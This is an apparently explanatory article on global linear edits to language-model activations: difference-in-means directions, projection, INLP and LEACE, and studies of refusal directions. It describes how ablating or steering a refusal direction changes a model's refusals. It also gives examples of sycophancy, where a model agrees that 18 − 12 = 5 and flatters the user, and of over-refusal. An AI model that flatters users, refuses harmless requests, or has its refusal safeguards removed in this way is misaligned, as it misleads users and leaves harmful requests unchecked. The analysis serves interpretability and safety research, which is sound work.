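# Input-dependent failures in language models and the limits of global linear edits

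## How a behaviour can be found and edited inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For every token, it computes long lists of numbers that carry information about the text so far and about what the model is likely to produce next. Researchers can inspect these numbers, and they can also change them while the model runs, which alters the output without retraining. The simplest such change is a global linear edit, which removes the same component from the numbers on every input.

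Researchers have tried such edits on several failures, including hallucination, in which a model states something false or unfounded as if it were fact. For example, a user asks where a half-remembered quotation comes from, and the model gives a book and a page number that do not exist. *Steering at the Source* (2026), a study of how to control a model's persona, defines hallucination more narrowly, as lacking the information and answering as though the model had it. For models that describe pictures, *Nullu* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the term object hallucination when the text misdescribes what is in the image, for instance by mentioning a fork beside a plate when the image shows only the plate.

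Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user, or flattery. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model agrees and calls the user brilliant. A model that cannot subtract might also agree, so they counted only cases in which the model gave the right answer when nobody had suggested a wrong one first.

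Harmful compliance means carrying out a request that the model should refuse, such as writing a text message to trick an elderly relative out of a bank password. Over-refusal is the opposite error, as when a user asks how to kill a frozen program on a laptop and the model refuses because it treats the question as a request for help with killing. Any change that makes a model refuse less across the board will tend to reduce over-refusal and increase harmful compliance.

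### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model first looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table. Every layer then does two things. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, also known as an MLP, transforms the vector at each token separately. Neither block overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, the stream after layer ℓ is

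h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

so at any depth it equals the starting vector plus everything that the blocks have added up to that point. (The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step.) After the last layer the model converts the total into a score for every possible next token.

An activation is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. In a model of moderate size, it has several thousand entries and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is an arrow of length one in the same space. Because the residual stream is a sum, an edit at one layer carries forward to later layers, which take the altered total as input and add to it.

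These methods require access to a model's internals. Outside researchers have that access only for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so most published experiments use models of about 1 to 70 billion parameters. Researchers often don't know whether the results hold for the largest closed models.

### Finding a direction from two sets of prompts

The most common way to find a direction for a behaviour is to compute a difference in means. Researchers run examples with the behaviour and examples without it through the model, recording the activations at a chosen layer and token. They then subtract the average activation of the second set from that of the first.

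Bas and Novak (2025) describe a typical method in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. For each of 50 behaviours, they wrote five prompts that elicit it and five that elicit the opposite or something neutral. They paired every prompt with 20 questions, for 200 examples per behaviour, and recorded the activations at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate.

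The arithmetic is the same for activations with three numbers as for those with several thousand. Suppose two examples with the behaviour give the activations (4, 1, 5) and (4, 3, 3), and two without it give (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). The averages are (4, 2, 4) and (1, 2, 0), and the difference is (3, 0, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing by 5 gives the direction r = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

The second entry varied in the same way within both sets, so it cancelled out. Subtracting the averages also removes the effects of wording and subject matter if both sets contain the same mix of them, leaving whatever consistently goes with the behaviour. If all the harmful prompts in a collection happen to be longer than the harmless ones, the difference will also contain some trace of length.

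Researchers also have to choose a layer and a token position. According to Barez and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues isolated a direction for refusal in 2024 by searching over layers and over the token positions that follow the user's instruction, then keeping the vector that worked best.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation x:

x' = x + a r

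The number a sets the strength of the steering. For example, with x = (1, 2, 3), the direction r from above and a = 5, steering gives (1, 2, 3) + (3, 0, 4) = (4, 2, 7). A negative a pushes the activation away from the behaviour.

Projection, which many papers call ablation, measures how much of the activation lies along r and takes away exactly that much:

x' = x − (x·r) r

Here x·r is the dot product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. For the same x it is 0.6 + 0 + 2.4 = 3. The edited activation is therefore (1, 2, 3) − (1.8, 0, 2.4) = (−0.8, 2, 0.6), and its dot product with r is zero. (If r does not have length one, the formula needs a division by its squared length.)

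For this x, steering with a = −3 would have given the same answer. But the activation (3, 2, 4) has 5 units along r, so steering by −3 leaves 2 units, while projection removes all 5. If an activation has no component along r, projection leaves it unchanged, but steering gives it a component of −3. Projection therefore removes different amounts from different activations, but it is still a global edit because it applies the same rule to every input.

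The length of the vector matters when it is added to an activation, but not when its direction is projected out. Adding the raw difference (3, 0, 4) moves an activation five times as far as adding r, but the two define the same projection. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that papers often overlook this difference. They give the example of Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal, who added a vector at full length in one experiment, removed only its direction in another, and took both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao, Li and Liu consider each operation sound, but argue that the vector is a different kind of mathematical object in each.

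A behaviour may need more than one direction. In that case researchers remove a subspace, meaning all the combinations of several directions, and the number of independent directions in it is its rank. They put the directions side by side as the columns of a matrix V, after adjusting them so that each has length one and all are at right angles. The projection becomes

x' = (I − V Vᵀ) x

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector as it is, and Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. Suppose the second direction is (0, 1, 0). The part of (1, 2, 3) inside the subspace is 3 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) = (1.8, 2, 2.4), and taking it away leaves (−0.8, 0, 0.6). Rank 2 is a heavy loss in a space of three dimensions, but in a space of four thousand it is a small fraction.

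To choose the directions, Yang and colleagues subtract the activations for a truthful image description from those for a hallucinated description of the same image. They do this for many pairs of descriptions, stack the differences into a matrix, and use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the differences.

A projection can also be built permanently into a model's weights. A block of the network ends by multiplying a vector z by a weight matrix W and adding the result, Wz, to the residual stream. With P = I − V Vᵀ, projecting the block's output gives P(Wz), which equals (PW)z. So one can compute PW once and store it in place of W, and those weights then cannot write anything into the subspace. Each column of W changes as x did in the example, so with the single direction r, a column (1, 2, 3) becomes (−0.8, 2, 0.6). Yang and colleagues edit the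 feed-forward weights of selected layers in this way. The edited model is still an ordinary file of weights, so it runs on ordinary software and needs no more computation than the original. To keep a direction out of the entire stream, one has to edit the token table, every matrix that writes to the stream, and any constant terms, since the stream is the sum of their outputs.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

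Subtracting one average activation from another always gives a vector, even when the two sets of prompts don't differ in any important way. To check whether activations contain information about a property, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activation. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and uses the total as a score.

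AUROC is a common measure of how well the scores work. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two sycophantic answers score 3 and 5, and two honest ones score 0 and 4. There are four ways to pair a sycophantic answer with an honest one, and the sycophantic answer scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC applies to any method that produces a score, even one without a trained classifier. Vennemeyer and colleagues, for instance, score each activation by its dot product with the difference in means.

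A flexible enough probe can reach a high AUROC by fitting noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing it with a probe trained on random labels. Even a sound result shows only that the information is present, and later layers may never use it. One way to test whether they do is to project the probe's direction out of the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes. If it changes, the direction probably mattered, but if it doesn't, the model may still hold the same information somewhere else.

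The best direction for reading a property also may not be the best one for changing it. Yao and colleagues show why with a change of units. If the first entry of every activation is multiplied by ten, a steering vector's first entry must grow tenfold to have the same effect, while a probe's first weight must shrink tenfold to give the same score. The two are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers of the same length.

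A sparse autoencoder doesn't need anyone to name the behaviour in advance, as probes and differences in means do. It is a separate small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total activity among the directions. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a practical survey of these methods, puts the usual number of directions at 16 to 128 times the number of entries in the activation, which is 64,000 to 512,000 directions for an activation of 4,000 entries. The strength of each direction is called its latent, and people label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Researchers can then set a latent to zero or turn it up. However, the reconstruction is never exact, and some latents stay at zero throughout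 training.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All these tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. If so, the dot product of an activation with that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

The idea owes much to a 2013 discovery about word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if a fixed difference in the vectors represented gender. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that the pattern was inconsistent even then. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. The phrase "linear representation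 hypothesis" caught on after 2022, and they count 11 new papers using it in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

The strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses has a direction, is false. Some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which a single direction cannot capture. The weak form claims only that some concepts have directions. There is plenty of evidence for it, but Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute it, because a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of the concepts it covers. They want each claim tied to a particular model, place inside it, concept and set of inputs. Barez and colleagues are less strict and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that is useful in some settings.

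Global edits are appealing largely because they ignore that last condition, the set of inputs. If hallucination or sycophancy had one direction that was the same in every context, a few hundred prompts would be enough to find it, and one projection would permanently remove it from the weights, with no retraining and no extra computation when the model runs. If no useful behaviour shared that direction, the edit would leave other behaviours intact. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of such edits, gives the hypothesis that such directions exist as the theoretical reason the edits can work at all.

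Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, reject the hypothesis in this ambitious form, which they read as the claim that each concept has one global direction that gives clean control over it. They argue that the effect of a steering vector depends on the individual input. The everyday examples also give reason for doubt. An invented page number and an invented fork both count as hallucinations when judged by the output, but the computations that produced them may have little in common. Does one fixed edit remove such a failure on every input, and if not, why not?

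## What a fixed projection removes and what it leaves

A fixed projection can remove some failures completely and others hardly at all, depending on where the failing activations lie relative to the normal ones. Activations with two or three entries are enough to illustrate five distinct arrangements. Suppose inputs come from two equally common contexts, A and B (say, arithmetic and medical questions), and researchers look for a direction in the pooled examples from both contexts.

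### One direction shared by every context

Suppose the failure adds 1 to the first entry of the activation, while the second entry reflects only the subject matter. In A, the activation is (1, 2) when the model fails and (0, 2) when it doesn't. In B, it is (1, 5) or (0, 5). The difference in means is (1, 0) in both. Projecting it out gives (0, 2) for everything in A and (0, 5) for everything in B, so later layers no longer receive any information that separates the failures from the rest.

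A transfer test can reveal this arrangement. A probe trained only on A should work equally well on B, and projecting out a direction found using only A should also stop the failure in B.

### A different direction in each context

Now suppose the failure adds e1 = (1, 0) in A and e2 = (0, 1) in B, and normal activations are (0, 0) in both. The average failing activation is (0.5, 0.5), so the pooled direction is (e1 + e2)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71). Projecting it out changes the failing activation in A to (0.5, −0.5) and the one in B to (−0.5, 0.5).

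These two leftovers keep half of each failure's squared length, but they average to (0, 0), where the normal activations are. A linear probe trained on the pooled data can do no better than chance, because any direction that gives the failures in A a positive score gives those in B an equally negative one. But a probe trained only on A or only on B still separates failures from normal activations perfectly.

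The same calculation works for any number of contexts. Let there be K equally common ones, each with its own unit vector u_i for the failure, and let every pair of these vectors have the same cosine c (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles). The pooled direction lies along their mean, m. The dot product of u_i with m is an average of one 1 and K − 1 copies of c:

u_i·m = (1 + (K − 1)c) / K

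The squared length of m is the same number, since it is the average of these dot products. Projecting out the direction of m therefore subtracts exactly m from each u_i and leaves u_i − m. By Pythagoras, the share of the squared length that remains is

1 − (1 + (K − 1)c)/K = (1 − c)(K − 1)/K

For 11 contexts with a cosine of 0.5, that is 5/11, or about 45%.

| Number of contexts | Share left, c = 0 | Share left, c = 0.5 | Share left, c = 0.9 |
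|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 5 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 11 | 91% | 45% | 9% |
| Very many | 100% | 50% | 10% |

Beyond a handful of contexts, the cosine between their directions matters much more than the number of contexts. The share of the signal left after projection is also the fraction that still reaches any later part of the network that reads along u_i. However large that share is, the leftovers always sum to zero across contexts, so a linear probe on the pooled data cannot detect them. Finding them requires projecting out the pooled direction and then training a new probe within each context.

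A global edit can still work when the failure has a different direction in each context. Removing the subspace spanned by e1 and e2 deletes the failure in both contexts, and removing a subspace of rank K does the same for K contexts. The same edit works without identifying the context. A rank-one projection removes the same direction from every input, in amounts that vary, but a rank-two projection can also remove different directions from different inputs, taking e1 from the failures in A and e2 from those in B.

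But the rank-two projection cannot remove e1 in A and keep it in B. If the first entry encodes, on medical questions, that the patient is a child, the projection deletes that information too. Every added direction carries this risk, so researchers who raise the rank need to measure what else the model loses.

### The same axis with opposite signs

Suppose that a single entry matters. In A it is +1 for failures and −1 for normal activations, and in B it is the other way round. Both pooled averages are 0, so the difference in means is a vector of zeros and gives no direction to remove. (This is the formula above with K = 2 and c = −1, where the share left is 100%.)

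Projecting out the right axis would still work, because projection removes a component whatever its sign. Steering would fail, because subtracting 2 moves the failures in A to the normal value but moves the normal activations in B to the failing value. The pooled search can also find the axis if the contexts are unbalanced. If three-quarters of the examples come from A, the difference in means points along the axis again, and projecting it out merges failing and normal activations in both contexts.

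The sign of this arrangement is a probe that does much worse than chance in a new context. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports an example in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. A direction that separated true from false affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, such as "The Sun is not a star", its AUROC was 0.079, which means it nearly always ranked false negated statements above true ones.

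The two truth directions were only partly opposed, though, with a cosine of −0.415. A general direction, halfway between them, ranked negated statements with an AUROC of 0.954. By the formula above, removing such a direction would leave about 71% of the squared length of each original direction, if the two are equally long. A direction can therefore be excellent for reading a property while containing less than a third of the signal. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, likewise traced the failure of earlier probes on negated statements to a truth signal that occupies two dimensions.

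The angle between two truth directions can change from layer to layer within one model. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations for statements about which country a city is in and the same statements with "not" added. The directions from false to true were opposite for the two sets in early layers, at right angles in middle layers, and aligned in later layers. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers had opposite truth directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but shared one in the 70-billion-parameter model. So whether one projection is enough for both sets of statements can depend on the layer and the model.

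### An exclusive-or pattern

Marks and Tegmark suggest that some of these directions track both truth and close association between words, such as "Beijing" and "China". Suppose a model represented each statement with only two entries. The first is 1 when the place names are closely associated, and the second is 1 when the statement contains "not". The true statements "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in Peru" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The false statements "Beijing is not in China" and "Beijing is in Peru" are (1, 1) and (0, 0). A statement is true when exactly one entry is 1, a pattern called exclusive-or (XOR).

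True and false statements both average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference in means is zero, and every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A nonlinear probe that can multiply the entries separates the statements perfectly, so we can test for this pattern by comparing linear and nonlinear probes on the same pooled data. The nonlinear probe works here because the second entry shows which context the activation came from. It would have failed in the example with opposite signs, where nothing in the activation showed the context.

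Removing either entry would prevent even a nonlinear probe from reading truth. But it would also remove the model's information about which places belong together, or about the word "not", and no search based on averages would suggest the edit.

Real models may rarely show the pattern in this pure form. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah conjectured that a language model with linear representations of two features also has a linear representation of their exclusive-or, even when the exclusive-or has no obvious use. The blog post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) describes experiments that were meant to refute the conjecture but supported it. In the example, this would add a third entry that is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. A global edit could remove that entry, but the first two would remain, and any later nonlinear block could recompute it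 from them.

### Behaviour that is wrong only in some contexts

In the last arrangement, the model uses the same internal signal for good and bad behaviour. Let the first entry of the activation vector be 1 when the model is about to agree with the user, and the second be 1 when the user's claim is false. To study sycophancy, researchers collect false claims and compare the activations when the model agrees, (1, 1), with those when it disagrees, (0, 1). The difference is (1, 0), which represents agreement in general. Projecting out this direction stops the model from endorsing 18 − 12 = 5, but it also removes the signal that would lead it to agree with a user who says 18 − 12 = 6.

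A more careful choice of direction does not help. For any linear edit P,

P(1, 1) = P(1, 0) + P(0, 1)

A projection of any rank that leaves justified agreement (1, 0) and justified disagreement (0, 1) unchanged must also leave sycophantic agreement (1, 1) unchanged. A projection can target sycophantic agreement only if the model itself marks that combination with a further entry, for example by representing agreement with a false claim as (1, 1, 1). The projection can then remove the third entry and leave the other two unchanged.

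To detect the damage, one has to run the edited model on true claims as well and count how often it now disagrees with a user who is right. Counting failures on false claims will not show the damage, and neither will a probe.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Researchers use two standard procedures to choose directions for removing a property from real activations. Both come from work on removing information such as gender from word and text representations, and researchers now apply them to truth and persona traits too.

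*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP first trains a linear classifier to predict the property. It then projects out the classifier's weight vector, which gives every activation the same score, so that classifier can no longer predict the property. A new classifier trained on the projected activations may still find some signal in other directions, so INLP projects out its weights too. This repeats until no new classifier beats guessing the most common label. The projections combine into a single matrix, which is the same for every input.

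INLP usually needs many rounds because the direction a classifier learns depends on noise as well as on the difference between the averages. Suppose the averages with and without the property differ by (1, 1), but the second entry is very noisy. A good classifier will rely almost entirely on the first entry. Projecting out that entry leaves a difference of (0, 1) for the next round to remove. Removing the (1, 1) direction instead would have made the averages equal in one step.

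Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, compared two ways of removing gender information from word vectors. A single projection along the difference in means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP), and it changed the similarities between other words less.

### LEACE and its guarantee

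*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. The result holds for every convex loss, including the usual training objectives for classifiers.

With a convex loss, the average loss over a set of scores is at least the loss at their average. A linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score at the class's average activation. If two classes have the same average activation, the classifier gives both the same average score, and giving every input that score would do at least as well. If the averages differ, a classifier whose score changes slightly along the direction of the difference does better than one that gives every input the same score.

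A yes-or-no property has only two averages and one difference between them, so removing one direction is enough. The ordinary difference-in-means projection therefore already has the full guarantee on the data used to compute it. With 18 classes, removing 17 directions is enough.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, achieves the same guarantee while changing the activations as little as possible on average. It subtracts the overall average μ from an activation and then whitens the result, which means rescaling the space so that the data vary equally in all directions and the entries are uncorrelated. There it finds the component along the difference in means. Finally, it undoes the whitening of that component and subtracts it from the original activation. For a yes-or-no property, these steps reduce to

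x' = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

where δ is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The fraction in brackets measures how much of the property the activation contains, using the direction that a good linear probe would use. The edit then moves the activation along δ.

For example, if μ = (0, 0), δ = (1, 1) and the two entries are uncorrelated with variances of 1 and 4, then the fraction for the activation (0, 2) is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. LEACE gives (−0.4, 1.6), and ordinary projection gives (−1, 1). LEACE moves this activation less because a high value in the second entry, which varies a lot anyway, is weak evidence of the property. Over the whole data set, the average squared change is 1.6 with LEACE and 2.5 with ordinary projection. LEACE also resets the property to its average level, while ordinary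 projection sets it to zero, which might be far from anything the model normally computes.

INLP can remove many more dimensions than LEACE. To erase part-of-speech information from BERT, a small older language model with 768 entries per activation, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still recover some of the information.

The guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the edit. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) tested both methods on seven traits, including sycophancy and hallucination, in three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted each edit on 120 examples, then trained and tested new probes on other examples. The probes' average AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.730 after LEACE and to 0.752 after INLP removed 20 directions. Removing random directions hardly changed it. So the edits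 found the relevant directions, but probes could still detect much of the trait information in new examples.

### Why the guarantee does not hold within a context

Ravfogel and colleagues warned that linear classifiers can fail to recover a property from a whole data set but still recover it from part of the set. In their example, no linear classifier can recover gender across a set of biographies, but one can among the nurses. They therefore trained each INLP classifier on people from a single profession, chosen at random each round.

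He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, analysed the problem for LEACE. Their experiments used image representations, but the algebra applies to any vectors. In terms of a failure in contexts A and B, the covariance between activations and the failure, which fixes the direction that LEACE removes, is

(1 − q) c_A + q c_B + q(1 − q)(ρ_B − ρ_A)(μ_B − μ_A)

Here q is the share of inputs from B, c_A and c_B are the covariances inside each context, ρ_A and ρ_B are the failure rates, and μ_A and μ_B are the average activations. LEACE removes the one direction along which this sum points. If c_A and c_B point in different directions, at least one of them survives in part, just as e1 and e2 did. An analogous result comes from Llama 3.3 70B. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used LEACE to erase one type of truth at a time, and probes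 trained on the other types still worked perfectly on their own type. (They also developed a staged variant, Stratified INLP, to separate shared from specific directions.)

The last term of the sum also adds the difference between contexts to the pooled direction. If a model hallucinates more often on medical questions than on arithmetic, part of that direction is the difference between medicine and arithmetic, and projecting it out will damage the model's representation of the topic. LEACE makes the whole sum zero. If the edited activations still differ on average between the contexts, and the failure rates differ, the last term is not zero, so the terms inside the contexts must cancel it and cannot both be zero. He and colleagues conclude that when a property's rate differs between contexts, no edit can hide it from linear classifiers both overall and inside each context unless the edit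 also removes the linear difference between the contexts.

The main test used chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The property to erase was the presence of a chest tube, and the contexts were patients with and without a collapsed lung. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. After LEACE, a linear probe on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But an attacker who knew the diagnosis and could use nonlinear probes still detected tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771.

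Not all of that came from pooling the contexts. When the researchers fitted LEACE on the same images they later attacked, a linear attacker reached only 0.564 in one group and 0.530 in the other. The greater harm was the loss of useful information. The AUROC of a linear detector for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. A version of LEACE that erased the tube signal within each diagnosis kept the AUROC at 0.865, with about the same leakage within the groups.

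### Erasing information and changing behaviour

Even when a newly trained linear classifier can't recover any information after the projection, a language model may still be able to, because it is not linear. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments, 35 rounds of INLP cut a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85%. In the example with a different direction in each context, the projected failures have the same average as the normal activations but are more spread out, and a nonlinear layer can use that difference to tell them apart. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) adds a step that removes such differences in spread before applying a nonlinear method.

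Behaviour can also change while the readable information stays the same. Steering preserves the differences between activations, so a new probe works exactly as well as before. Razdan and Balamurugan report a similar result for edits that shrink directions without deleting them, with retrained probes averaging an AUROC of 0.928 both before and after such an edit. Directions from similarly accurate probes can also differ in how much they influence behaviour. Marks and Tegmark tried to make LLaMA-2-13B label false statements as true. Moving activations along a difference in means produced 77% of the full effect, compared with 13% for the direction of a trained classifier with similar accuracy.

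Two edits with the same guarantee can also have very different effects. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, fitting the edits one layer at a time because each edit changes the input to the next layer. LEACE raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while an older method that ignores correlations between entries raised it to 3.24. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the harm depended much more on which directions were removed than on how many.

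The same study tested for bias using a classifier that predicted people's professions from BERT's representations of their biographies. The classifier's rate of correct predictions differed between men and women by 0.198 on average. After LEACE removed gender, the gap fell to 0.084, while accuracy dropped only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose most of the way back, to 0.158, even though linear classifiers still couldn't detect gender in the pooled data.

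For sycophancy and hallucination, Razdan and Balamurugan measured only how well probes worked after LEACE and INLP. They did not test the edited models' written answers. Belrose and colleagues had asked for behavioural tests on concepts much narrower than parts of speech. Refusal is a convenient place to start because refusals are fairly easy to count before and after an edit.

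## Refusal and harmful compliance: distinct directions with a shared core

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues argued that refusal is better described by a cone, a set of several independent directions and their combinations.

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. A user may ask a text-only model to transcribe a recording, or ask it to fix an essay without pasting it in. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether all these refusals have the same direction. It sorts prompts from four public benchmarks into 11 categories. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice that a model isn't qualified to give. Two cover requests beyond the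 model's abilities, including those that treat it as a person with a body, and two cover requests too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. The last comes from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

For each category, they computed a difference in means between harmless prompts and prompts that a model should decline, using three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

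### Eleven categories, two clusters

The categories had different directions. In Gemma, the only model with a full set of published cosines, a typical pair of directions had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6. The highest was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes, and the lowest was −0.06, between incomplete requests and XSTest.

The directions form two clusters. One contains the six safety and policy categories and XSTest, and the other contains the four kinds of request that the model cannot carry out or understand. The published cosine similarities average 0.71 within the first cluster, 0.64 within the second, and 0.42 between the two.

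Sampling noise does not explain the differences, because directions from separate samples of the same category had average cosines of 0.97 or more. Subject matter does not seem to explain them either, since every category covered many subjects and all 11 included prompts about politics and law. If anything, the method may understate the differences. All the categories except XSTest used the same pool of harmless prompts, and subtracting a similar average from each tends to make the directions more alike.

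The average cosine over all 55 pairs is 0.55. If every pair had that cosine, removing the average direction would leave about 41% of each direction's squared length, by the formula for pooled directions.

### Why more refusal means more of both kinds

Joad and colleagues tested whether steering along directions this different affects different requests. They chose 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts so that the unedited model refused half of each kind, then strengthened refusal along each of the 11 directions in turn.

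In Gemma, refusal rose to between 92% and 100% on harmful prompts and between 93% and 100% on harmless ones. The other two models behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen. A model that refuses everything responds correctly to exactly half of these prompts, and nearly all the steered models scored within a few points of 50%.

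Suppose a model computes a refusal score for each request and refuses when the score is above 5. Four harmful requests score 3, 6, 8 and 9, and four harmless ones score 0, 2, 4 and 7. The model refuses three of the harmful requests and one of the harmless ones. Steering that adds 2.5 to every score makes the model refuse the remaining harmful request but also a second harmless one. Adding 6 makes it refuse all eight.

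This kind of steering never changes the order of the scores. The harmful request at 3 stays below the harmless requests at 4 and 7, so no fixed addition can make the model refuse the first and answer the other two. Projecting out the direction would set all eight scores to zero, so they would no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

A global edit cannot fix harmful compliance because, as with agreement, whether compliance is right depends on the request. To correct only the mistakes, an edit needs some information about the request. Methods that strengthen refusal only when a request looks harmful are based on this idea.

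The trade-off is less severe at low strengths. In one series of tests on Llama, the unsteered model refused 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones. Gentle steering raised the refusal rate to between 46% and 60% for harmful prompts, depending on the direction, and to between 30% and 34% for harmless ones. Most directions increased refusals of harmful prompts slightly more than refusals of harmless ones.

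In Gemma, the gap between the two refusal rates was widest at the lowest steering strength tested, where the model refused 89–97% of harmful prompts and 20–29% of harmless ones. It is unclear how much of that gap came from steering, because the unsteered model should, by design, have refused 50% of the harmless prompts, and steering towards refusal should not have lowered that rate.

### What the categories share

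Directions estimated from a single category mostly transferred poorly to the others, but a direction estimated from all the categories had a broad effect. The size of that effect is uncertain because the averages over several samples of prompts in the paper's appendix are roughly half the figures in its main table. In separate tests, removing the safety direction left about 30% to 50% of non-safety refusals in place.

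Even so, the results suggest that a single direction can capture much of refusal if researchers estimate it from varied data. Averaging over many categories tends to cancel what is specific to each and keep what they share. The 2024 finding is therefore compatible with the 11 distinct directions, since one direction can have a broad effect without being the only one involved.

To find out what the categories have in common, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split each of Gemma's activations into 16,384 latents. For each category, they ranked the latents by how much more often each was active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on harmless prompts that it answered. About 880 latents were in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories, and the researchers call these a shared core. The rest of the top latents matter for only some kinds of refusal, such as those involving requests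 to transcribe audio or legal disclaimers. Steering along the average direction of ten highly ranked latents produced the same trade-off between the two kinds of refusal, while random latents had much weaker effects.

This account explains how different directions can have the same effect on refusal rates. In a simple example with three-entry vectors, the first entry represents the core and the other two represent the tails of two categories. The directions (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71) have a cosine of only about 0.5, but steering along either raises the core entry by the same amount. If the core determines whether the model refuses and the tail determines the reason it gives, the model will refuse equally often under either direction but give different reasons.

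Gemma gave different reasons for refusing depending on the steering direction. When the researchers asked it how to steal money from an old lady and steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. When they steered along the general safety direction, it replied that stealing was illegal and immoral. Over 25 prompts, every refusal along the first direction cited the model's limitations, and every refusal along the second cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where safety was the most common reason along both directions.

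The researchers also rewrote the prompts behind some directions to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. In the clearest case, they turned harmful requests into requests the model couldn't carry out, and estimated a new direction from them. Steering along it raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites had smaller effects of the intended kind, and two had none.

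The size of the core is uncertain. The shared harmless prompts make the lists more alike, and each list contains 1,000 latents, far more than the ten that were enough for steering. The researchers read the activations just before the answer began, when refusal may already have been determined, so earlier tokens might show less overlap. Features that are inactive until others are suppressed would not appear on any list. The meaning of individual latents is also unclear. GPT-4 labelled one core latent as commissioned messages that harm the public when given examples from all the data, but as requests for unsupported media when given examples from one category.

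### Refusing harmless requests

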